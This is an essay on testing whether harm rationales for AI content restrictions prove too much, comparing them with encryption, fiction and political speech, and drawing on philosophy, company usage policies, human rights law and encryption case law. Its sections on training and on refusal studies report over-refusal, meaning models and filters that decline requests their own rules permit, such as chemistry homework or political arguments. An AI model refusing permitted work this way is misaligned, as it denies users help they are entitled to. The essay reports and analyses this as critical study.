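# Harm Rationales for AI Content Restrictions: Testing Whether They Prove Too Much

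## What it means for a harm rationale to prove too much

Laws, company policies and training limit what generative AI models produce. The people who set these limits usually cite harm, and one of the most common reasons they give is that an output could help a criminal, so the company should block it. End-to-end encrypted messaging could help a criminal too. Only the sender and recipient can read the messages, and drug dealers value that privacy as much as other users do. If that reason were enough, companies should also block encrypted messaging, but most people who give it for blocking AI output would reject that conclusion.

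An argument "proves too much" when its reasoning would also establish a conclusion that its own supporters reject. Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, traces the phrase through nineteenth-century textbooks, including James Gilbart's *Logic for the Million* (1857), which describes an argument that would also prove points neither side in the dispute admits. Rejection by both sides matters because a conclusion is "too much" only for people who reject it. Scott Alexander (2013), in *Proving Too Much*, gives the example of someone who says that you cannot be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God. By the same reasoning, you could not disbelieve in Bigfoot, because nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either.

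In this test, a content restriction is any law, company policy or trained behaviour that stops an AI model from producing some kind of output. The harm rationale is its defenders' argument that the output would cause or assist some harm or wrong. To test the rationale, one picks a protected practice, such as encryption, privacy or fiction, as the comparison practice and asks whether the rationale would also count against it. The parallel argument is the same reasoning applied to the comparison practice instead of the output.

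"Harm" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary talk. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may rightfully use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others", which philosophers call the harm principle. To say what counts as harm, philosophers usually start with Joel Feinberg's definition in *Harm to Others* (1984), a wrongful setback to someone's interests, the things they have a stake in. A fraud victim is harmed in this sense because the fraud both sets back their interests and wrongs them. *Harm* (Cohen, 2018) works through cases that meet only one of these two conditions. A man with a hangover is worse off, but nobody has wronged him. Feinberg's imaginary person so frail that a sneeze could knock him over suffers a real setback, but he has no right that everyone around him stop sneezing.

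Offence, unlike harm, is an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or shock, caused by another person's conduct. A story can disgust a reader without damaging anything he has a stake in. Feinberg did allow the law to restrict some seriously offensive conduct under strict conditions, but he justified this with a separate principle rather than a broader definition of "harm".

A real harm does not by itself justify restricting speech. Cohen treats harm as necessary but not sufficient for interference. Schauer points out in *On the Relation Between Chapters One and Two of John Stuart Mill's On Liberty* that Mill defended freedom of speech as a distinct principle, in a separate chapter from the one on harm. A person can therefore accept that some speech sets back people's interests and still think the state should not interfere with it.

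### Who restricts, and what the law asks of them

A state restricts an output by making it a crime or a civil wrong to produce or spread it, or by requiring companies to prevent it. The state enforces these rules with fines and prison, and users cannot escape them by choosing another product. Mill had this kind of power in mind. As Howard observes in *Freedom of Speech*, people have strong interests in saying what they think and in hearing others, and those interests make coercive limits on communication hard to justify.

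A company restricts what its models may be used for through a published usage policy, which it enforces with filters and account bans. It has much more freedom to impose restrictions than a state does, partly because of ownership. Cohen notes that a householder may stop a visitor from giving a speech in the living room even if the same speech would harm nobody in the street. He says private colleges have this authority too, but would be extremely unwise to use it because colleges exist for open inquiry. Similarly, an AI company may have every right to refuse a kind of output and still give a bad reason for refusing.

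Training is the least visible way to restrict a model's output. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them, which gives it a tendency to refuse. No one consults a rule when a request arrives. The tendency can spread to requests that merely resemble the examples, causing over-refusal, in which the model declines something that the company's own rules, properly applied, would allow. Any explanation the model gives for a refusal is also generated text and may not match the developers' reason.

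The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government at every level, but not private parties, to abridge the freedom of speech. When a law singles out speech because of its content, courts ordinarily apply strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, which means roughly that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same end. Few laws survive this test. Some categories of speech are unprotected, including incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity and sexual images of real children. The Supreme Court is reluctant to add new categories. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010) it declined to add depictions of animal cruelty and rejected the government's proposal to decide such questions by weighing the value of a kind of speech against the harm it does to society.

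None of this binds a private company. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court held that a private non-profit running public-access television channels was not a state actor, so the First Amendment did not govern how it treated the people who made programmes for them. Under the Amendment, an AI company may refuse lawful requests for a poor reason or none, unless officials have coerced it to refuse. Lawyers still dispute how far the Amendment protects a model's output, but the test for proving too much does not depend on the answer, because it examines the reason for a rule and not the rule's legality.

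### The form of the charge

Written out in full, the argument about the criminal has three lines:

1. Companies should block whatever could help a criminal.
2. This output could help a criminal.
3. So the company should block this output.

The parallel argument keeps the first line word for word and changes the case:

1. Companies should block whatever could help a criminal.
2. Encrypted messaging could help a criminal.
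3. So the company should block encrypted messaging.

The second line of the parallel argument is plainly true, and the conclusion follows from the two lines above it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject the general principle, and without that principle the argument about AI output is unsupported.

People seldom state the principle behind a restriction. They go straight from "this could help a criminal" to "so block it", and the critic has to supply the principle that connects the two. This is a weakness in the procedure, because a critic who supplies a broader principle than the defender holds will refute a claim the defender never made.

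Philosophers of argument have studied this kind of reply under several names. Juthe (2008), in *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, gives the example of someone who argues that there are probably no moral principles because people cannot agree on what they are. People also disagree about the exact height of mountains, but nobody infers that mountains have no height. According to Juthe, such a refutation is stronger the more clearly the two arguments are parallel, the parallel's premises are true, and its conclusion is false. The encryption case does well on the first two counts, but the third depends on the audience. Encrypted messaging is lawful and ordinary in most democracies, so most people there will find a ban unacceptable, but some police chiefs would not.

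Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, argue that two arguments are parallel when they share a "deep structure", an abstract description that fits both and determines whether each is any good. Two arguments with the same deep structure are therefore both good or both bad, and a difference in subject matter is relevant only if it affects whether the conclusion follows. Juthe objects to tying parallelism to logical form. He instead requires a one-to-one match between the features that support the conclusion in each argument, and he takes from J. L. Mackie a case where these features match although the forms differ.

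The target in that case is an argument for a divine government of the universe. It holds that I have most reason to do what secures my own happiness and also most reason to do what morality requires, that the two would sometimes conflict without a moral governor, and that there is therefore a moral governor. Mackie compares this to a general who reasons that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army must withdraw or perish. The army must not perish, and it must not withdraw because that would let down its allies, so the general concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. Everybody can see that his argument fails. The religious argument must make the same mistake, which is to settle a question of fact by what it would be convenient to do. Juthe points out that the comparison would succeed even if nobody could state the hidden premise.

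### Gaunilo's island

The classic instance is Anselm of Canterbury's attempt, in the *Proslogion* (1078), to prove that God exists from the idea of God alone. Anselm reasoned that even a fool who denies God understands the words "that than which nothing greater can be thought", so such a being exists at least in the fool's understanding. But existing in reality as well is greater than existing only in the understanding. If the being existed only in the understanding, one could think of something greater, which contradicts its description. Anselm concluded that it exists in reality too.

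*Gaunilo's Reply on Behalf of the Fool* answers with a parallel argument about a Lost Island, described as richer and more delightful than every other land. You understand the description, so the island exists in your understanding. It is more excellent to exist in reality too, so if the island did not, any real land would surpass it. Therefore, the argument goes, you can no longer doubt that the island exists somewhere in the ocean. Gaunilo remarks that if he accepted this, he would not know whom to think the greater fool, himself or the man who offered the proof.

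The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* compares a version of Anselm's argument with the island argument, premise by premise. If both arguments are valid, a defender of Anselm must find a premise that is true in his argument but whose counterpart in the island argument is false. Alvin Plantinga thought the difference was that knowledge has a natural maximum, which is knowing everything, while islands have none, since another palm tree would always improve them. On his view, the phrase "the greatest conceivable island" therefore makes no sense. *Ontological Arguments* objects that past a certain point more palm trees just crowd the beach, and that the parody works equally well with the highest conceivable score on a test that has a maximum score. A defender of a content restriction must likewise find a premise that is true of the AI output and false of encryption.

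The entry also explains why critics use parodies. A critic who can show directly that a premise is false or that a step does not follow should do that, but often they can't. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is much easier to feel sure that the ontological argument is no good than to say exactly what is wrong with it, and the same is true of many arguments for banning things.

### Three things the charge can mean

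Mizrahi complains that the older textbooks treated different accusations as one. Someone who says an argument proves too much may mean that it has a false premise, that its premises give inconclusive support, or that its form is invalid. Each fault calls for a different repair, so it helps to know which one the critic means.

Suppose a company will not let its model write a scene in which a woman poisons her husband, on the grounds that a model should never describe how someone commits a crime. The scene does describe that, so the conclusion follows from the rule. But if nobody should describe how someone commits a crime, then publishers should withdraw most detective novels, which the company's own staff would call absurd. On the false-premise reading, the general rule must therefore be false as it stands. The company can drop it or replace it with a more careful rule, such as one about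 detailed and usable instructions.

The charge of inconclusive support suits arguments whose conclusions are meant to be only probable. Suppose someone argues that because fraudsters have used AI models to write convincing emails, stopping models from writing business emails would probably do more good than harm. Fraudsters have also used telephones, but cutting off the telephones would not plausibly do more good than harm. This objection accepts that fraudsters use the emails and that this is some reason for concern. The parallel works as what philosophers call a defeater, a consideration that takes away the force of a reason without contradicting it. It shows that misuse alone is not enough to support the conclusion, though more evidence, such as how much fraud there is and how many users are honest, might be.

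Suppose a filter's designer reasons that every request for a bomb recipe is a question about chemistry, and this is a question about chemistry, so this is a request for a bomb recipe. Both premises may be true, but the form of the argument is invalid. The same form would let us argue that every ransom demand sent by encrypted message is a private message, and this note to a doctor is a private message, so this note is a ransom demand. Those premises are true and the conclusion is false, and no extra facts about chemistry would make the form valid. Hardly anyone would defend the reasoning once they saw it written down, but a badly designed filter can behave as though it were sound and refuse to help a student with homework about oxidation.

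The same flaw can be described as a bad form or a bad premise. "This could help a criminal, so the company should block it" is invalid as stated, because nothing connects the two claims. Adding the principle that companies should block whatever could help a criminal makes the argument valid, but the principle is false. Woods and Hudak observe that any invalid argument can be made valid this way, which is a good reason not to be impressed by validity alone. For content restrictions, the readings worth arguing about will usually be that a premise is false or that the support is inconclusive.

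### What a defender can say back

The most natural reply for a defender is still Anselm's, that the principle does not cover the comparison. Answering Gaunilo's *In Behalf of the Fool*, Anselm says his reasoning fits only that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and he promises to find the lost island and hand it over to anyone who can apply the reasoning to something else. The defender of a restriction might similarly say that "help a criminal" always meant giving the criminal knowledge or skill, which a messaging service does not supply. Whether this works depends on whether the defender used the words that way before encryption came up.

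A defender can also admit that the principle was too broad, and then narrow it. The new version might say that companies should block only what gives a criminal substantial help that he could not easily get elsewhere. Narrowing often improves a principle, but it can also be a way to avoid the objection. Juthe gives an example from a Swedish debate about logging people's internet use. A local newspaper asked readers who saw privacy as a mere obstacle to catching criminals why they lock the lavatory door. Defenders of logging can easily reply that lavatories are nothing like the internet. Juthe therefore advises aiming the example at the general claim behind the policy, that whoever has nothing to hide should not object to being watched, because its defender then has to write a better one. If he makes an exception for "natural needs", someone will ask why a conversation with a friend is not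 a natural need. A narrowed principle has to rest on a difference that is relevant to the harm and that its author would apply to other cases too.

The defender may also say that nobody meant the principle to be decisive. That an output could help a criminal is a reason to block it, but other reasons can outweigh it. Cohen treats harm this way when he says that it makes interference *pro tanto* permissible, meaning permissible as far as that consideration goes. The defender can then accept the parallel with encrypted messaging. There is some reason to block it too, but the safety of everyone's bank details and private letters outweighs that reason. However, "so block it" no longer follows for the AI output either. The defender must also say what the reasons against blocking the output are and roughly how strong they are.

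Finally, a defender can accept the unwelcome conclusion. Some people would ban end-to-end encryption, and the parallel doesn't work against them because it depends on what the other person already believes. Juthe gives the example of a man who opposes active euthanasia because nobody can ever be sure a patient's life will not again seem worth living. The same reason counts against letting patients die by withholding treatment, so he has a problem only if he approves of that. If he opposes both, he avoids the problem but has a larger position to defend. Someone who accepts a ban on encryption for the sake of consistency also has more to defend, and will lose allies who only wanted a safer chatbot.

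### A bad reason for a good rule

If none of these replies succeeds, the rationale has failed, but the restriction may still be justified. Inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is faulty is itself a fallacy, called the argument from fallacy. Gaunilo did not make this mistake. He was a monk who believed in God without any doubt, and he praised the rest of Anselm's book. He thought only that this proof did not work. In Juthe's terms, a parallel argument refutes an argumentation without refuting its thesis.

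A company might refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent on the grounds that the chemistry of poisons alarms people. That reason proves too much, because it would also justify removing the toxicology books from every university library. The refusal is still right, because the output could help someone kill a great many people and hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it. The company should keep refusing but give a better reason. Doing so will probably also improve where it draws the boundary, since a rule about alarm and a rule about mass killing would forbid different questions.

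The effect of a failed rationale depends on who has to justify the restriction. Under strict scrutiny, the government carries the burden of proof, so courts will ordinarily strike down a content-based law if its only justification fails. The First Amendment places no such burden on a company. Customers and critics can still ask the company for a better reason, and if none emerges after repeated requests, that is some evidence against the rule, though far from a refutation.

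Another worry is that the charge of proving too much itself proves too much. *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a dispute about shrimp. One writer had argued that it is better to save infinitely many shrimp from torture than to save one person, because there is some chance that shrimp suffer and suffering adds up. A commenter replied that there is also some tiny chance that electrons suffer, so the same reasoning would have us save infinitely many electrons. The post argues that the logic of the shrimp argument was fine, so any error was in a premise, which the commenter should have identified. It adds that many sound arguments have the same form, and that the electron example gives us no reason to doubt that saving infinitely many humans from torture is better than saving one.

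The complaint is correct about a careless version of the charge. Sharing a form with a bad argument does not make an argument bad, because the bad one may simply have worse premises. The post gives an example: a shrimp has a nervous system, whereas nothing suggests that any given event would hurt an electron more than please it, so there is no reason to act on the electron's behalf. This difference defeats the electron parallel. However, the complaint is wrong that the charge can only attack an argument's logic. On Mizrahi's false-premise reading, the critic accepts the logic and reasons back from an unacceptable conclusion to a false premise. This requires the other premises of the parallel to be at least as acceptable as those of the original. The premise "encrypted messaging could help a criminal" easily meets that requirement.

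The objection is partly right, because the charge shows that a rationale has a flaw without showing where. Oscar Cunningham made this point in the comments under Alexander's essay, and another reader, Gilbert, added that the charge always relies on an analogy, which the other side can dispute. Both points are correct, and they are reasons to keep examining the rationale after drawing the parallel.

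The test therefore runs in this order:

1. State the reason for the restriction as its defenders would, including the general principle that they leave unspoken.
2. Choose a comparison practice that the defenders themselves want to protect and that resembles the AI case in the respects the reason mentions. A remote or insulting comparison tends to backfire. Juthe cites research by Bryan Whaley in which audiences judged people who used such rebuttals less ethical and less competent than people who made the same point directly.
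3. Apply the reason to the comparison without changing its wording, and see whether it yields a conclusion that the defenders reject.
4. Look for a relevant difference between the two cases, starting with any that the defenders propose.
5. Decide what follows. If a relevant difference turns up, write it into the reason. If none does, the defenders must weigh the reason against others, find a new one, or accept the conclusion about the comparison practice as well.

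## Stating the reason behind a restriction

You can test a reason for a restriction against encryption or fiction only if it is stated as a general principle that could apply to things other than AI models. Companies seldom publish their reasons in that form. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services for "real money gambling", and the nearest explanation it offers is that everyone has a right to safety and security. To test that rule, you would first have to complete the argument by working out whose safety gambling threatens and how. For example, a gambler might lose his rent money.

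A principle can be tested when it specifies the output, who it would harm, how it would harm them, and how likely or serious the harm must be before a company should refuse. Published rules nearly always name the output and often name the victim, but they tend to leave out how the output would cause the harm.

### Where companies publish their reasons

OpenAI publishes its rules for customers, *Usage policies* (2026), separately from its description of how its models should behave. The rules took their current form on 20 November. Most groups of prohibitions open with a line or two of explanation, such as "People are entitled to privacy", and then list the prohibitions without explaining them individually. The line about safety and security introduces twelve prohibitions, including weapons development, gambling and "unsolicited safety testing", and it can hardly be the whole reason for every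 one.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI released the newest version on 29 October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values. One of them is minimising harm, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as keeping within fixed safety limits and considering the likely effects of a model's actions. That value is too general to imply any particular refusal, so the tester has to look at individual rules.

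In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, a short list of uses that OpenAI rules out everywhere, such as building weapons of mass destruction, had not changed. But he noticed that OpenAI now describes the purpose of its highest-ranking rules differently, with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not exposing private information or breaking the law. A company can therefore keep a rule and change the reason for it, so a tester should note which version a reason comes from.

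Anthropic puts more of its reasoning in writing. Its January 2026 constitution describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Anthropic says that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It sets only a few absolute limits, such as never helping to make biological weapons. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. A tester can find plenty of reasons in the constitution, but most are considerations for Claude to weigh, including whether it would cause a harm itself or help someone else cause it. A list of considerations rarely commits Anthropic to one principle. Anthropic's usage policy is closer to OpenAI's, with lists of forbidden uses under headings.

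Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI was a short list of banned activities. Google reserved the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where substantial public benefits outweighed the harm. This suggests that it treated the harms behind its rules as considerations that others could outweigh. Meta's policy for its Llama models lists some activities under headings that name a harm, such as a risk of death or bodily harm. xAI's January 2025 policy in effect required users to obey the law and harm nobody, and otherwise let them do as they liked.

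In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity. Specific rules are easier to test. xAI's "Harm nobody" is compatible with almost any theory of harm, so a critic who refutes one theory has not shown that xAI held it.

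### The Model Spec's three classes

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) sorts content into three classes according to the exceptions it allows. Prohibited content means sexual content involving minors, which the model must refuse even if the user supplied the text and only wants a translation. Restricted content includes information hazards, such as a precise recipe for methamphetamine, and private information, such as a mayor's personal phone number. The model may not produce restricted content even for historical or educational purposes, and the only exception is for work on text that the user has already provided. The model may produce sensitive content in a suitable context. For example, it may quote an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s to explain what is wrong with it, but it may not write a new one.

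The class shows how firm a rule is, but a tester also needs to know why OpenAI has the rule, and OpenAI explains some rules much better than others. The rule on information hazards identifies the harm, since it forbids detailed steps for activities that could hurt people or damage property. A comment beside the rule on targeted political persuasion explains OpenAI's concern. The rule against hateful content defines the content but gives no reason, and the rule on erotica and gore gives none either. One of the clearest explanations in the document is for the exception for transforming a user's own text, which OpenAI justifies by saying it adds little risk.

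In the same document, OpenAI promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules "and reasons behind" its models' behaviour, so a critic who asks for the missing reasons is holding the company to its own standard. When OpenAI introduced an earlier version in February 2025, it described one chapter as "fully covering all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse". "Reasons" here seems to mean occasions for refusing, which a company can list in full without explaining any of them.

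### Motives other than harm

Some restrictions protect the AI developer. One of the three goals OpenAI lists at the start of its 2025 Model Spec is to keep its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to weigh legal, financial and reputational harms to Anthropic, but otherwise to give the company's interests no special weight.

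Calling a company's bad publicity "harm" is misleading. Suppose a company stops its model from writing jokes about a president because a screenshot might embarrass the company. Bad publicity sets back the company's interests, but a newspaper that truthfully reports the joke does not wrong the company, so the setback isn't harm in Feinberg's sense. Avoiding embarrassment may be a good business reason for the restriction, but it gives nobody else a reason to think that the jokes hurt anyone, and a legislature could not use it to justify a law.

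Legal motives need different handling. If a company declines to print song lyrics because it fears a copyright suit, a tester who wants to know whether the refusal makes sense should examine the reason for the copyright law, since the company's fear comes from that law.

A company can give a harm rationale for a rule that also serves another purpose. OpenAI forbids customers from training certain other models on its outputs, on the grounds that training can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. This rationale is plausible, but the ban applies to models intended as "alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's own, and it makes no general exception for a competitor with excellent safeguards. A rule designed only to stop capabilities spreading without safeguards would depend on the safeguards, so the stated reason does not explain the ban's scope. This doesn't prove that OpenAI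 is protecting its market, but a tester should record the commercial motive as a separate possibility.

### Splitting a rule with several reasons

Companies often defend one rule with several reasons, and a critic who tests them together will not know which one failed. The treatment of political persuasion in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec shows how to separate them. Under the spec, the model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It should also refuse when a 41-year-old father of two who plans to vote for Candidate X asks for arguments tailored to him to change his mind, and instead give him general arguments for the other candidate.

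The first refusal rests on manipulation:

1. Companies should not produce messages that exploit a particular person's weaknesses to change his political views.
2. The letter to the neighbour would do that.
3. So the company should not produce the letter.

This argument hardly applies to the father, who has asked for the persuasion himself. OpenAI's explanation for declining him is that otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Written out, that is a different argument:

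1. Companies should refuse a harmless request if granting it would make a rule against harmful requests easy to evade.
2. Tailoring arguments to the father would make the rule against manipulation easy to evade.
3. So the company should not tailor arguments to the father.

The argument about evasion assumes that the rule against manipulation is worth protecting, so it fails if the argument about manipulation fails. But even if a critic showed that fear of evasion would justify refusing nearly everything, the argument about manipulation would still support refusing to write the neighbour's letter.

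Splitting up the reasons can be unfair to a defender whose case is cumulative, because three modest reasons may together justify a rule that none would justify alone. The remedy is to test each reason separately, discard any that fail, and then ask whether the rest together justify the rule.

### What a complete reason contains

Human rights law allows a state to restrict expression only under three conditions. They come from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The first is legality, which means the restriction must be in a law precise enough for people to know what it forbids. The second is a legitimate aim, which the treaty limits to protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The third is necessity and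 proportionality, which means the restriction must serve the aim and no milder measure would do.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, added in a 2011 general comment that a state must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat. The comment, as the Global Network Initiative quotes it, also applies the treaty's conditions to restrictions on websites, blogs and search engines. Article 19 binds only states, but its conditions are still useful for evaluating a company's rules.

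In *Position: AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Calvet-Bademunt turned legality, legitimacy, and necessity and proportionality into criteria that engineers could check when drafting rules on disinformation. He applied them to the public policies of eight leading providers as they stood on 21 January 2026 and found vague prohibitions, "under-specified theories of harm" and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives.

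A rule on disinformation needs a theory of harm, which is an account of how the content hurts someone. For example, a false message that polling stations close at six, when they close at eight, could keep someone from voting, while a false message about a candidate's height would harm nobody. A rule against "misinformation" covers both, and only a theory of harm explains why a company should care more about the first. If the company doesn't state its theory, the tester has to supply one and risks misrepresenting the company's reasoning.

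The paper argues for a position, and its author works for The Future of Free Speech, an organisation that campaigns for wider protection of expression. He also relies on companies' public wording, and they may have fuller internal guidance. OpenAI said in 2025 that the public Model Spec might not include every detail. But users see only the public wording, so they would not see an explanation given only in internal guidance. Others have made related complaints. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) concludes that developers still struggle to meet human rights standards in their policies, citing a 2024 analysis from Calvet-Bademunt's organisation. A comment published by the University of Oxford (2026) expresses regret that Claude's constitution leaves such standards out.

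Article 19 and the test for proving too much can give different answers. Public morals are a legitimate aim under the treaty, so a rule against shocking content might meet that condition even though shock is offence, not harm. The reason for the rule could still prove too much if it would also justify removing horror books from bookshops.

### When a model refuses and nobody has said why

A policy's wording is only part of what restricts users, because models are also trained to refuse some requests. Besides rewarding refusals, developers often filter out training data related to forbidden requests, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes. The resulting refusals can be uninformative. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt quote Google's Gemini replying "I'm unable to help you with that", which gives no rationale that a tester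 could examine.

*That Violates My Policies* (The Future of Free Speech, 2025) reviewed the usage policies of eight developers and tested their models with more than 500 prompts on sensitive political and social issues, asking for arguments and social-media posts from particular viewpoints. It found that xAI's Grok 4 was the most open to contested issues, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5, then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were the most restrictive and often refused politically sensitive requests.

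Developers have since replaced these models, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products. A count of refusals also can't separate a deliberate restriction from an accident of training. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, has the same limitation. It found that models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression, but left open whether anyone had designed them that way. If nobody did, there is no original reason to find, and a critic can only test the best reason someone could give for leaving the behaviour as it is.

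When a company has chosen a restriction deliberately, its published examples are often the best evidence of its reasons, particularly when they come in pairs. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI lets the model write an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn that excludes parents, but not one that excludes white people. The reason that fits both examples is that nobody should lose a chance of housing because of race or another protected characteristic. A defender of the restriction would also be happiest to argue for this reason. Hurt feelings don't explain the difference, because the advertisement that excludes parents can hurt people too. Unfair treatment of groups that have long faced discrimination also fits poorly, since white people in Brooklyn are not an obvious case.

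The strongest fair reading is the most plausible principle that explains both what the company refuses and what it allows, and that the company's defenders would accept as their own. If two readings do equally well, a critic should test both. A principle more plausible than anything the company could have meant is not a fair reading, because a critic who tests it will judge the rule sound for a reason nobody gave.

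### A worked example: political campaigning

OpenAI's current usage policies forbid "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. The ban is listed under the heading "Empower people". OpenAI explains there that people should be able to make decisions about their lives and communities, so it does not allow uses that manipulate or deceive them.

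The reason fits some items better than others. Telling voters the wrong date for an election deceives them. A volunteer who drafts an honest leaflet about bus fares is also campaigning, but he deceives nobody and gives his neighbours something to think about. It is harder to see why OpenAI bans campaigning, so the rest of the example deals only with that ban.

OpenAI's other document helps to fill the gap. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI lets the model write a persuasive speech for a candidate, provided it addresses a broad audience, and forbids messages aimed at the vulnerabilities of particular people or groups. A comment mentions the models' growing powers of persuasion and refers to the usage policies' ban on campaigning, "including the generation of political messaging at scale". The worry therefore seems to be about quantity and about exploiting weaknesses, and not about persuasion in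 general. With the output, the victim and the link all filled in, the argument runs:

1. Companies should not supply a tool that lets political groups cheaply mass-produce messages likely to change people's votes by exploiting their weaknesses.
2. A model that writes campaign material on request is such a tool.
3. So a company should not let campaigns use its model.

The reconstruction can be tested because a targeted advertising service could replace the model in the second line without changing the first. But it doesn't cover the bus-fare leaflet, which exploits nobody's weaknesses. To justify banning the leaflet too, the defender must add either that the company cannot tell honest campaigns from manipulative ones or that so few are honest that a total ban does little harm, and each of these arguments needs its own test.

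Writing the first line as "nobody should try to change how people vote" would misstate OpenAI's reason, because OpenAI lets its model write a speech for a candidate. That principle is easy to refute, since it would condemn every canvasser and newspaper editorial, but refuting it would leave OpenAI's actual reason unanswered.

Defenders are more prone to the opposite error of writing a principle so narrow that it fits only the case at hand, such as "companies should not let AI models write campaign material". This principle cannot prove too much because no comparison practice falls under it, but it only repeats the rule without giving a reason for it. Defenders can repair it by asking why it mentions AI. If their answer is that a model can write a million different letters overnight, each suited to its reader's fears, then the principle should describe producing letters in that way, without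 mentioning AI.

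## Choosing practices to compare with: encryption, privacy and fiction

A reason for restricting AI content will usually apply to many other things once it is stated without mentioning AI. For example, roads, kitchen knives, public libraries and encrypted messages all help criminals. Some of these comparisons test a reason better than others, and a critic who chooses a poor one makes the objection easy to answer.

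### What makes a comparison fair

The practice must share the feature that the rationale relies on. Suppose a company stops its model from explaining how to remove the hidden location data from a photograph, because missing data makes crimes harder to prove. This is an enforcement-burden rationale, one that would restrict something lawful because it makes crimes harder to detect or prove. The company's reason applies directly to encrypted messaging, which also hides evidence. Kitchen knives are a poor comparison because they help people commit crimes but don't hide the evidence. They would better test a rationale about downstream misuse, the harm that occurs when someone freely chooses to act wrongly with what a model gave them.

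The practice must also cause real, documented harm. A critic who compares the location data with locked diaries will hear that hardly any investigation has failed because of a diary. Any rationale that requires a minimum level of harm would not restrict diaries, so the comparison doesn't test that rationale. The best evidence of harm is an admission by someone who still defends the practice, such as a court that upholds a right while conceding that some criminals will benefit.

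Finally, the rationale's supporters must agree that the practice should stay protected. Legal protection is decent evidence that many people value a practice, but a particular supporter may think the law is wrong. It is better to ask supporters whether they value a practice such as encryption before drawing the comparison, because afterwards they have a motive to decide that they never cared much about it.

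### Encryption: how it works and what it costs

Encryption mathematically turns a readable message into scrambled text that only someone with the right key can turn back. How private the message is depends on who holds the key. Telegram's ordinary chats are encrypted between the user's phone and the company's servers, so Telegram can read them. Its optional "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted. In a typical system of this kind, each phone creates two linked keys, a public one that it shares freely and a private one that it never reveals. Each phone then combines its own private key with the other's public key to produce the same shared secret, which the company carrying the messages cannot work out. The company may still know who wrote to whom and when.

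An investigator who serves a warrant on such a company therefore gets scrambled text. The company also cannot check the messages on its servers for known images of child abuse. Investigators can still seize a phone, question the person at the other end, work undercover or study the records of who contacted whom, but most of these methods take more effort and require a suspect. Encryption clearly does some harm, though how much is open to dispute because nobody can count the crimes that encrypted messages hide. When the US government defended its controls on encryption in the 1990s, a State Department official correctly said that encryption could conceal the communications of terrorists and drug smugglers.

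### Encryption in the American courts

That official's statement comes from a case about publishing code. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to share it with other researchers. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence to "export" it. Later rules counted posting such code on the open internet as export, and they covered code on a floppy disk but exempted the same code printed on paper.

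In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that this distinction "would prove too much in this era of rapidly evolving computer capabilities". They expected computers to respond to spoken commands soon, and said the government could not gain the power to license speech just because a machine acts on it. The comparison still holds, since computers now do respond to spoken commands.

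The panel's opinion is no longer precedent. In September 1999 the full court voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion in its order, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). The government then relaxed its export rules, and the full court never decided the question. The Sixth Circuit did hold in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but courts still disagree about how far that protection extends. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a company wanted to distribute its designs for 3D-printed guns. The judges accepted that code could be protected speech but, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), they found that the company had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. In August Defense Distributed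 (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether anything like this must be shown for code that communicates.

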